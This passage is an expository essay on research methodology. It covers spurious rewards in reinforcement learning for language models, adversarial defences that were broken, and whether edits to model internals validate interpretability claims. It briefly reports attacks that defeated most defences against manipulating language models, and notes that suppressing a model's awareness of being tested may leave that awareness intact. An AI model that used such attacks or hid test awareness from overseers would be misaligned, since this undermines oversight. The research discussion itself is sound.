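*Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021), by Jan Stanczuk and colleagues, found that the critics' estimates were not close to the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of real and generated images. Training uses only small batches of images, and methods that measured the distance between batches more accurately produced worse images.

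A simple example helps explain why. Suppose that real data take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and that a batch contains one real value and one generated value. The distance for the batch is the gap between them. A perfect generator, which matches these frequencies, has an average gap of 8/9, while a generator that produces 0 every time has an average gap of 2/3. Training to minimize the exact batch distance would therefore favor the generator with no variety. Larger batches reduce the problem, but images vary in so many ways that no practical batch is large enough. The distance also compares images pixel by pixel, which is a poor guide to what people see. Moving a striped shirt slightly to the left can change many pixels, even though the image looks almost the same.

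The limit on how sharply the critic's scores can change may be what really helped. In 2018 William Fedus and colleagues found that a penalty designed to enforce this limit also improved GANs that did not use the Wasserstein distance. The main harm of the false explanation was lost research time, since anyone who believed it had good reason to work on a more accurate critic.

### Rewards that carry no information

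Companies now train language models on mathematics by having them write several answers to a problem, checking each answer automatically, and making the successful ones more likely. In a common version of this method, called GRPO, an answer with reward *r* pushes the model by an amount proportional to

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

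If one answer in four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so *A* is about 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. The obvious explanation for any improvement is that the model learns from the rewards which answers are right.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this with a *matched control*, a comparison intervention of the same size and kind that lacks the ingredient credited with the effect. They kept the training the same but assigned rewards at random, which makes the average value of *A* zero for every answer, right or wrong. In separate runs, they rewarded wrong answers, or any answer that the model put in a box, as its instructions required. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, which scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, before this training.

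| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that true rewards did. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, mostly improved little or got worse when trained on such rewards.

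Shao and colleagues found that Qwen wrote 65 per cent of its answers partly as Python code, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to more than 95 per cent. Without any training, making Qwen begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points, but the same sentence lowered Llama's score.

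It was still unclear how random rewards could favour code, or anything else. In June 2025 Shao and colleagues suggested that this was a side effect of clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change the probability of a word. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent. A word with a probability of 0.5 hits the limit at 0.6, but a word at 0.85 would hit it at 1.02. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the limit doesn't restrict that word's rise. Over many updates, clipping could strengthen whatever the model already tended to do. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but presented clipping bias as the explanation in the abstract of their February 2026 revision.

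Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagreed. In their runs on the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of words, and accuracy often rose with clipping switched off. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the training signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. That calculation is less convincing than the experiment, because the ordinary part is random and tends to cancel out over many steps, while a small bias from clipping adds up. But Shao and colleagues had also trained without clipping, and their results varied from run to run with no dependable gain.

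Chen and colleagues proposed that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. They measure the expected damage as *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*, where *n* of *G* answers are correct. With 16 answers, the damage is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when either fourteen or two are, so the formula alone does not favour strong models over very weak ones. The damage also equals all the useful signal that true rewards would have given, so the formula can explain why random rewards damage a strong model less, but not why the model improves.

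Another possibility is that Qwen had already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model, and it often answered correctly without the full question. It completed none of the problems on a newer test. When Wu and colleagues then trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, only true rewards produced steady gains. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the model's internals in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* and also concluded that spurious rewards made Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

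Part of the gain may reflect a starting score that was measured too low, rather than an improvement from training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen scored much higher before training when the standard chat format was left out, and that training largely brought the model up to that level. Shao and colleagues reported that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that a training method credited with better reasoning should at least beat what a good prompt achieves without training.

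But memorised test questions cannot explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated problems and copies of an OLMo model saved at different stages of its original training. They gave the same written answers and the same random rewards to two copies, one saved at the end of general training and the other shortly after the developers had switched to more selective, task-focused text. When the earlier copy had written the answers, the later copy gained an average of 4.5 points over 16 runs, while the earlier one gained 0.6. The later copy's best run rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent, but nobody could have identified that run without knowing the right answers.

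In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real questions. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23 per cent. The model cannot have learned arithmetic from random text, so the training must have brought out an ability it already had. The model may have learned to solve that kind of problem from the task-focused text, even if that text contained none of the test questions.

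*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, still describes the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. There may be no single answer. Memorisation probably accounts for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but it is a poor explanation for OLMo's gain on new problems.

The belief that better scores came from better rewards caused problems. Many researchers had tested new training methods mainly on Qwen, and Shao and colleagues found that two of these methods often failed on other models. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at a 2026 conference recommends testing on several families of models and including spurious rewards as a control. True rewards still worked best in the original experiment, and with them Qwen's use of code eventually fell as its answers in ordinary language improved.

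### Defences against altered images

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Researchers have proposed many defences, which they usually test by using the network's gradient to search for such changes. If the search finds few, the defence appears to work.

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. All nine were meant to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of them made the gradient unreliable, so the attacker's search missed harmful changes that still existed. Using attacks adapted to each defence, the researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The remaining two defences trained the network on altered images and did not depend on making the gradient unreliable.

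Here the claim about the effect was also false, as it probably was for iniparib. The defences lowered the success rate of a particular test, which was a surrogate outcome for safety from attackers. One warning sign, which requires no new theory, is the failure of a search that can change an image without limit. Such a search should always succeed, because it can replace the image with a picture of something else, so a failure means the search is faulty.

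These defences were research proposals, so the main harm was probably wasted effort, but a company that relied on one would have had much less protection than it thought. The problem continued after researchers knew about it. In 2020 Carlini and three others defeated thirteen more published defences. In October 2025 a larger group that included him tested twelve defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the group's attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve defences.

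## Does a successful edit to a model's internals show that the explanation was right?

There is a good case that a successful edit shows the explanation was right. A probe can only show that a property is correlated with some activations. An edit changes the activations and keeps everything else about the run the same. If a researcher predicts that adding a certain direction will make a model answer more truthfully, and the model then does so, the added direction caused the change.

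Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe how researchers usually argue from a successful edit. They use a rule of thumb to pick a place in the model that might be responsible for a behaviour, then edit the activations there. If the model's answers change as expected, they count this as evidence that they picked the right place. For example, someone who edits one spot and finds that the model now places the Eiffel Tower in Rome may conclude that the model stores the tower's location in that spot.

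A successful edit is strong evidence that the explanation was right if edits rarely succeed in places that have nothing to do with the behaviour. If they often do, the success is weak evidence, for the same reason that a theory's success means little when false theories succeed easily.

### Editing a fact in the wrong place

In each layer of most language models, attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the activations at each word separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which is the input to the next layer.

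Kevin Meng and colleagues designed an editing method, ROME, on the assumption that models store many facts in the MLPs of their early and middle layers. ROME makes a small change to the weights of one MLP, so that a model which puts the Autonomous University of Madrid in Spain will put it in Sweden instead. They chose which layer to edit by a technique called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
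2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activations at one word in a few neighbouring layers.
4. See how much of the lost probability comes back. If it rises to 0.462, the restored activations have recovered half of it.

A large recovery suggests that the restored activations carried the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether it also predicts where an edit will work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, already completed correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at a layer, taking the word with the largest effect, and then used ROME to write a false answer into the same layer. They scored the edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

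$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

If ROME works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best on facts that tracing places in the layer being edited. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in scores across layers and facts, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well away from layer 6.

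The correlations are less surprising than they look, because there was little variation to explain. The average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. If an edit works at almost every layer, its success at one layer can't show that the fact was stored there.

Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the editing task that were closer to causal tracing. In one, the edit had to restore the true answer after noise was added to the subject. Tracing then predicted success to some extent, though the choice of layer still predicted it much better. They still think tracing is a reasonable way to study where facts are stored. Meng and colleagues used tracing to choose the layer that ROME edits. Editing that layer works, but apparently not because tracing had found the facts there, so the original justification for ROME looks doubtful.

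### A route the model never used

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) suggest how an edit can succeed in the wrong place. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number *x*, computes the three activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so it copies its input.

Only the third activation carries the input to the output. The first changes with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input.

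Now suppose that a researcher runs the network on 5, runs it again on 1, and patches activations from the first run into the second to see which of them carry the input. The results are:

| Run | First activation | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 5, no patch | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, no patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, third activation patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, first activation patched | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
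| Input 1, second activation patched | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, patched along a mixture of the first and second | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last row is the strange one. Patching the first activation does nothing and patching the second does nothing, yet patching along a mixture of them changes the output from 1 to 5. The mixture is the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives it a length of 1. The run on 5 has a position of 5/√2 along this direction and the run on 1 has a position of 1/√2. The patch moves the activations along *v* by the difference:

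$$\frac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2} = (2,2,0)$$

Adding (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch got the information about which input to copy from the disconnected activation and changed the output through the dormant one. The third activation, which carries the input in every ordinary run, is still 1.

A researcher who saw only the patched output would conclude that the network stores its input in the first two activations. But if she fixed both activations at zero to stop the copying, the network would copy exactly as before.

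The patch works because it includes the movement along (1, 1, 0) but omits the movement along (1, −1, 0), which normally cancels its effect on the output. When the input rises from 1 to 5, the first movement alone would raise the output by 4, the second would lower it by 4, and the third activation raises it by 4, so the output rises by 4 in total.

### The same thing in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They gave it sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". Other researchers had already worked out much of how the model does this. A few attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use the signal to avoid that name and copy the other one.

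The position of the repeated name has only two possible values, so a single direction might represent it. Makelov and colleagues looked for one with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it gives the desired answer. They patched between pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the names. They searched two places at the last word of the sentence, the MLP in layer 8 and the residual stream just after that layer. The earlier work gave no reason to think this MLP played a part in the task.

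In the table, a fall of 100 per cent would mean the model no longer preferred the original name on average, and a larger fall means the preference reversed.

| What the patch replaced | Fall in preference for the original name | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| The trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
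| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, patching the trained direction had a sizeable effect, but replacing the entire activation made the model slightly more confident in its original answer. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that cannot affect the rest of the model. The direction in the residual stream, however, had about the same effect whichever way they patched it.

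In an experiment that is harder to explain away, Makelov and colleagues made an MLP with random weights, trained a direction inside it, patched along that direction, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the preference for the original name more than patching the direction in the real MLP did, although the random weights had not been trained on names or sentences. The MLP only needed to be between the heads that send the signal and the later heads that read it, because some trace of the signal passes through its activations and it can write to the place those later heads read from.

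They then tested factual recall, using 40 pairs of facts that a larger version of GPT-2 recalled correctly. For each pair, they trained a direction to change the model's answer, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching along these directions often worked, although patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. The directions stopped working when their disconnected part was removed.

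This offers an explanation for what Hase and colleagues had found. Write *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> for the activations inside an MLP on two prompts and *W* for the weights that turn them into the MLP's output. Patching from B into A along a direction *v* changes the output from *Wu*<sub>A</sub> to

$$Wu_A + c\,Wv, \qquad c = v\cdot(u_B - u_A)$$

A permanent change to the weights can have the same effect as the patch. Changing *W* to *W* + *ab*<sup>T</sup>, where *a* = *cWv* and *b* is any list of numbers for which *b*·*u*<sub>A</sub> = 1, turns *u*<sub>A</sub> into exactly the patched output. ROME makes the same kind of small change to the weights. So wherever a patch can use a dormant route, a weight edit can use it too, whether or not the layer ever stored the fact. The changed weights affect every word, not just the patched one, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made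 almost no difference to the predictions. They did not show that the edits in GPT-J took such a route, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called these directions an "interpretability illusion". Several of the researchers who developed DAS objected to an early version of their argument. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that the directions exist but regard them as an ordinary part of how networks represent things.

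Their best argument uses the small network that copies its input. Makelov's test for an illusion is to remove the part of a direction that does not affect the output and see whether the effect of patching shrinks. The direction of the third activation, (0, 0, 1), fails this test, even though everyone agrees that this activation is the true carrier. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the part of (0, 0, 1) that lies along them is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching the input 5 into the input 1 along that remainder gives an output of only 1.8, instead of 5.

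The same arithmetic for the misleading direction gives 2.6, so in this network the test ranks the true carrier below the false one. Rescaling each remainder to length 1 before patching does not help, because both directions then give 5. The test must be more informative in GPT-2, where it clearly separated the residual stream from the MLP. But the example shows that a shrinking effect alone does not prove that a direction is misleading.

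Wu and colleagues also doubted that the MLP direction was a real finding, because patching it reversed only 4.2 per cent of the answers in a task that GPT-2 gets right more than 90 per cent of the time. They pointed out that a model's preference can fall by a large fraction without changing its answer. If a model gives one of two names a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, its preference for that name falls by about half, but its answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues replied that at least seven heads contribute to this task, so a patch to one component should not be expected to reverse many answers.

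In their experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say that a direction trained this way only returns one particular answer and would probably fail on any other fact. This is a fair criticism of how the experiment used DAS, but a weaker defence of edits in general, because people who edit facts often care about one fact at a time.

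The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the paper it criticises. The conference version says that the effect seems strongest when training overfits a small set of examples. The longer version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), grants that the misleading direction is in some sense a "necessity of linear algebra". Wu and colleagues say that well-supported cases would be interesting "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to call a route real if the network has it but does not use it. Whatever it is called, an unused route does not explain why the unedited model behaves as it does.

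Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measure part of the disagreement by comparing the effect of patching a trained direction with that of patching the whole activation at the same place. Patching the whole activation involves no training, so it transfers only what the network itself computed. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way, as the movement along (1, −1, 0) does in the little network.

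This is common. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, a direction trained by DAS in the last activation before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire activation did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, from producing the largest possible effect to matching the effect of replacing the whole activation. Deeper inside the models they studied, trained directions also changed the output, mostly by small amounts, at places where replacing the whole activation had no significant effect.

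A researcher who trains a direction to have a large effect should expect to find one. She can still learn something from the experiment, but the size of the effect doesn't measure how much the network relies on that direction.

### How often does the wrong place work?

Wang and Veitch tested inference-time intervention, a well-known method for making a model more truthful, on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The method trains a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then adds a direction to each selected head, based on the difference between that head's average activations for true and false answers.

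As a control, they applied the method to 16 different random sets of 16 heads. It worked much better on the selected heads, and on the random ones it often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Many people would have concluded from this, without further tests, that the selected heads were special.

But the method calculates its directions from the same activations it uses for its probes. A head with a poor probe therefore gets a poor direction, and editing that head may fail for that reason alone. To compare the best possible edit at each place, Wang and Veitch trained the model to prefer truthful answers but let the training act only through the heads they had chosen. They scored the results by multiplying a grade for truthfulness by a grade for informativeness, since a model could otherwise do well by saying very little.

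With these better edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training through all the heads, but in many cases the 16 random heads did too. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each did about as well as training through all the heads, even though none of the five had an accurate probe.

A rough calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that exactly one of the 1,024 heads is responsible for truthfulness and that editing it always works. If editing also works for 5 in 24 of the others, about 213 wrong heads would pass the test. A head picked at random and edited successfully would then have about a 1 in 214 chance of being the right one, up from 1 in 1,024. Researchers don't pick heads at random, but however likely their choice was to be right beforehand, a successful edit multiplies the odds by only about five. That figure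 is itself uncertain because it comes from a sample of 24 heads.

There are two reasons to interpret the result cautiously. Wang and Veitch restricted where each edit could write, but the strength of the edit could depend on the outputs of every head in the same layer, so editing "a single head" is a looser restriction than it sounds. Training can also give a head a function it did not have before. Successful editing is still poor evidence that the selected heads play a special part in the unedited model, because heads that nobody had reason to suspect could be edited just as successfully. But the experiment does not rule out such a part, and the selected heads kept a slight advantage when Wang and Veitch looked at the probabilities the model gave to fixed multiple-choice answers.

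### An edit that the model computes from

Some edits are much better evidence. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained language models on a puzzle for which the researchers knew exactly what a correct edit should do. The model reads a list of moves on a four-cell board and writes down the state after each move. The state consists of the current cell and an extra bit, 0 or 1. The cell depends only on which moves came before, while the bit also depends on their order, so the model has to track the bit as it reads.

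The researchers then edited the activations at the point where the model had just written the bit. They flipped the internal value but left the written text unchanged. If the model uses the internal value as its record of the state, it should apply the next move to the edited value rather than the written one.

Checking whether the model responds correctly to different instructions after an edit is a more demanding test than checking whether its answer changes. Suppose a puzzle describes a lamp that is on, and an edit is meant to make the model treat it as off. The model should then write "off" if the next instruction is to leave the lamp alone, and "on" if the instruction is to press the switch. An edit that merely pushed the model towards writing "off" would produce the wrong answer in the second case.

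Shih and colleagues used two versions of the puzzle, based on the eight-element mathematical groups Q<sub>8</sub> and D<sub>8</sub>. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the next bit followed from the edited state 80 per cent of the time in Q<sub>8</sub> and 91 per cent in D<sub>8</sub>, compared with about 2 per cent for the same kind of edit in random directions. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's answer usually changed to match.

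They also checked whether the edit transferred the next answer along with the state. They copied the activations from a real run in which the bit had the opposite value but the next move led somewhere else. If the copied activations contained the next answer, the model should have repeated it, but it followed its own next move in 80 per cent of the Q<sub>8</sub> cases and 90 per cent of the D<sub>8</sub> cases. When the model wrote out the whole sequence itself, its final answer agreed with the edited state 72 per cent of the time in Q<sub>8</sub> and 85 per cent in D<sub>8</sub>.

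The results were similar in a second model, Mistral-7B. Copies of both models trained on the same moves and final answers, but without writing down the intermediate states, performed at chance. Training with the intermediate states had evidently taught the models to use what they wrote as a working record.

Here the edit's success does support the explanation, because it is hard to think of a false account of the mechanism that would have predicted the right answer for whichever move came next. But the experiment depended on a puzzle with known rules, and nobody has a rule for exactly what a model should write next if it becomes, say, slightly more honest.

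### Steering at 77 times the natural size

Shih and colleagues then tried a common kind of steering vector on the same Q<sub>8</sub> puzzle. A *function vector* is an average of the outputs of a few attention heads while the model performs a task. Adding one produced the intended next state in 64 per cent of new examples, not far short of the 80 per cent from editing the bit directly. The answers alone could not show whether the two interventions worked in the same way. At most 13 per cent of the function vector (measured by squared length) lay in the part of the activations where the researchers had found the bit, so the vector either affected the bit indirectly or produced the intended states without it.

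They looked more closely at two language tasks. Qwen changed verbs from present to past tense, and Llama translated English words into Spanish. In each task, the model saw ten examples and then a new word. A correct prompt might pair "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato". A shuffled prompt paired the same words wrongly, so the model could no longer infer the task from the examples. Adding the function vector while the model processed a shuffled prompt made the right answer more likely again.

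One explanation is that the function vector recreates the activations the model would have had on the correct prompt. If so, copying those activations into the same place should also work, and the vector should still work when shrunk to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts. Shih and colleagues tested both predictions, with several other vectors of the same size as the function vector as controls. They expressed each effect as a percentage of the effect of copying in the correct activations at the last word in every remaining layer.

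| Change at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activations copied in | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Function vector, usual size | 54.4 | 82.4 |
| Natural difference, enlarged to the same size | 61.2 | −10.1 |
| Function vector for a different task, same size | 66.5 | −2.8 |
| Random direction, same size | 17.5 | −31.6 |

Both predictions failed. The function vector worked only at its usual size, which was 77 times the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. At that size, it did not put the activations where a correct prompt would have put them.

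The controls gave different results in the two models. In Llama only the right function vector helped, so its direction clearly mattered. In Qwen, a vector for a completely different task did at least as well as the one for past tenses. An experimenter who had tested only the past-tense vector would have seen a substantial improvement and might have credited it to something the vector contained about past tenses. (The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so we can't say that the wrong vector was actually better.)

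This doesn't mean that Llama is generally more selective than Qwen, because the task, layer and steering strength also differed. Shih and colleagues chose one setting for each model because steering worked well there. They also copied in the correct activations only at the last word of the prompt. The model may represent the task at earlier words or across several layers, and a vector could still be mimicking that representation in a way the experiment didn't detect.

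They did rule out the possibility that adding a large vector quickly sets up a normal internal record of the task, which then persists without the vector. When they added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it some layers later, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited until late in the network to subtract it. The vector therefore had to stay in place through most of the computation, but the experiment does not show how the later layers used it.

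### A vector for correct answers that favoured wrong ones

Researchers often build a steering vector by subtracting a model's average activations on bad answers from its average activations on good ones. The obvious explanation for the vector's effect is that it represents whatever makes the answers good. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that it may instead represent how probable the model finds an answer, whether or not the answer is correct, since models usually give correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones.

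The two explanations make different predictions when the model already favours a wrong answer. The vector should help the correct answer if it represents correctness, but the wrong answer if it represents the model's own preference.

Yu and colleagues tested this in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, with questions about social bias and safety. They built each vector from questions on which the model already favoured the correct answer. On new questions of the same kind, the vector raised the probability of the correct answer more than that of the wrong answer. But on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer, the same vector at the same strength raised the probability of the wrong answer more.

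Suppose a model gives a wrong answer twice the probability of the right one. If steering multiplies the right answer's probability by 1.1 and the wrong answer's by 1.3, the wrong answer becomes about 2.4 times as probable as the right one. Yu and colleagues measured these relative gains but did not count how many answers changed, so the vector may have strengthened existing mistakes more often than it created new ones.

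The same problem made it hard to distinguish the effects of foul air from those of foul water. In the questions used to build the vector, the model always preferred the correct answer, so the difference between good and bad answers could not separate correctness from preference. A test on similar questions would not have separated them either. If a model already favours the right answer on 80 per cent of a test, and the vector helps it on those questions and hurts it equally on the rest, the average will still improve considerably. The harm falls on the questions the model was getting wrong, which are presumably the ones the edit was meant to fix.

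Other results fit their explanation. Yu and colleagues trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, labelled only by which answer the model gave a higher probability. Although its training included no correct answers, one such probe in a Qwen model picked the correct answer to 78 per cent of four-choice science questions, so it could easily be mistaken for a detector of truth.

They also trained a probe on school mathematics problems that the model usually got wrong, so that the correct answer was always the less common one. If the activations reflected only the model's preference, this probe should have learned to choose unpopular answers and done badly on ordinary problems. But it chose a correct solution to 71 per cent of the ordinary problems, compared with 79 per cent for a probe trained on problems that the model usually got right. So preference seems to matter, but the activations probably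 also contain something more closely tied to correctness. The steering experiment covers only one small model and two sets of questions, and other vectors may not reverse in the same way.

### What an edit does establish

If a model's answers change with an edit and not without it, the edit caused the change. This supports a claim about the edit's effect under the conditions tested. For a steering vector, those conditions include its strength and the answers the model already favoured.

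If the researcher made the edit in an early layer, its success also shows that something in the later layers responds to it. To show that the model normally uses the edited activations for the behaviour in question, the researcher needs other evidence as well, especially about what happens in the model without the edit.

Makelov and colleagues had better evidence for the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 than its passing the comparison that the MLP direction failed. They measured how much each attention head and MLP contributed to the direction in ordinary runs. Only the heads that earlier researchers had identified as sending the signal contributed differently depending on which name came first. The layer-8 MLP did not, although a patch could force it to. So the model's activations move along this direction when the order of the names changes, and the patch reproduces a change that happens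 in ordinary runs. In the puzzle that Shih and colleagues used, the extra evidence came from what the model did next with the edited value.

Edits that remove a behaviour need the same caution. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that an edit trained to suppress a behaviour may do so through an otherwise unused pathway, leaving the pathway that normally produces the behaviour intact. They haven't tested this, but the small copying network shows how it could happen. Setting its second activation to minus half the input makes the output 0 every time, so the copying seems to have stopped. But the third activation still contains the input, and any other part of a larger network that read it would still receive a perfect copy. Similarly, an edit that stops a model from mentioning that it is being tested could leave that information intact elsewhere in the model.

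## If tests show that it works, does the mechanism matter?

People took aspirin for pain for about a century before anyone found out how it works. Scientists still don't fully understand how general anaesthesia works, or why electrodes in the brain calm the tremors of Parkinson's disease, but doctors use both. An engineer whose edit reliably makes a language model more truthful could take the same attitude and leave the explanation to others.

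### Are good trials enough?

*Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) uses these medical examples to argue that a good trial can establish a treatment's effect by itself. Howick works in evidence-based medicine, a movement that ranks kinds of evidence by how much doctors should trust them. Randomised trials rank near the top, and reasoning from mechanisms ranks near the bottom or is left out.

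American drug regulation follows a similar principle. The Food and Drug Administration's labelling rules (FDA, 2017) require a prescription drug's label to include a section on its mechanism of action. If nobody knows the mechanism, the manufacturer only has to say so there.

Reasoning from mechanisms also has a poor record. It led doctors to bleed their patients, to put babies to sleep on their stomachs, and to prescribe the drugs that killed people in the arrhythmia trial. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are supposed to treat, an effect that would be hard to predict from how they usually act.

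A mechanism can mislead even when data support it. In 1987 researchers compared 2,656 women who had taken oestrogen after the menopause with 3,437 who had not. Over ten years or more, the women on oestrogen seemed to die less often from everything except cancer. This was plausible because oestrogen appeared to lower blood fats, widen blood vessels and make clots less likely. But a large randomised trial in 2002 suggested that hormone treatment increased the risk of heart disease and stroke. The earlier studies had also found that women who did not take hormones were more likely to be murdered. Oestrogen can't plausibly prevent murder, so the two groups probably led different lives.

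Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that to establish a cause, scientists need evidence both that it makes a difference to the effect and that some mechanism connects the two. Places with more storks may have more births, but that doesn't show that storks bring babies. Illari (2016) explains how each kind of evidence makes up for the main weakness of the other. A correlation between two things may be due to an unknown third factor, and finding a mechanism that links them makes this less likely. An unknown mechanism may also cancel out the effect of a known one, and a correlation is evidence that this has not happened.

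Randomisation deals with the third factor directly, because it assigns treatment by chance, which that factor cannot influence. Russo and Williamson's argument is therefore strongest when nobody can run a trial, as with smoking. They point out that doctors did not fully accept that smoking causes lung cancer until they knew a mechanism. Doctors had earlier rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence that antiseptic washing prevented fever after childbirth, arguably because there was no germ theory to explain it. Howick replies that many people died because of these delays, so it would be odd to treat them as a model.

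A 2001 study of prayer makes a better case for requiring a mechanism. In July 2000, Leibovici randomly divided 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996 into two groups and arranged a prayer for one of them. That group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, years before the prayer, and the differences were statistically significant. Howick thinks ordinary criticism is enough to dismiss this result. The prayer made no clear difference to deaths, the other differences were tiny, and Leibovici may have picked two favourable outcomes from many. These criticisms are right, but doctors have accepted other trials with the same faults. Most readers look for the faults in this one because they already know that a prayer in 2000 cannot shorten a fever in 1995.

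Williamson told Howick that they might be talking about different things. In Williamson's view, scientists don't need to know the details of a mechanism, only that a suitable one exists, and a randomised trial can provide evidence of that. This makes the thesis much easier to accept, but it also means a good enough trial could supply both kinds of evidence, which is close to what Howick had been arguing.

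Howick accepts that mechanistic reasoning can sometimes replace a trial, provided researchers have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome, know how those mechanisms respond to the treatment, and have allowed for complexity and chance. He gives the example of a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe. Studies had already shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, so it ought to help patients breathe, and a trial confirmed that it did.

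### Using a result somewhere else

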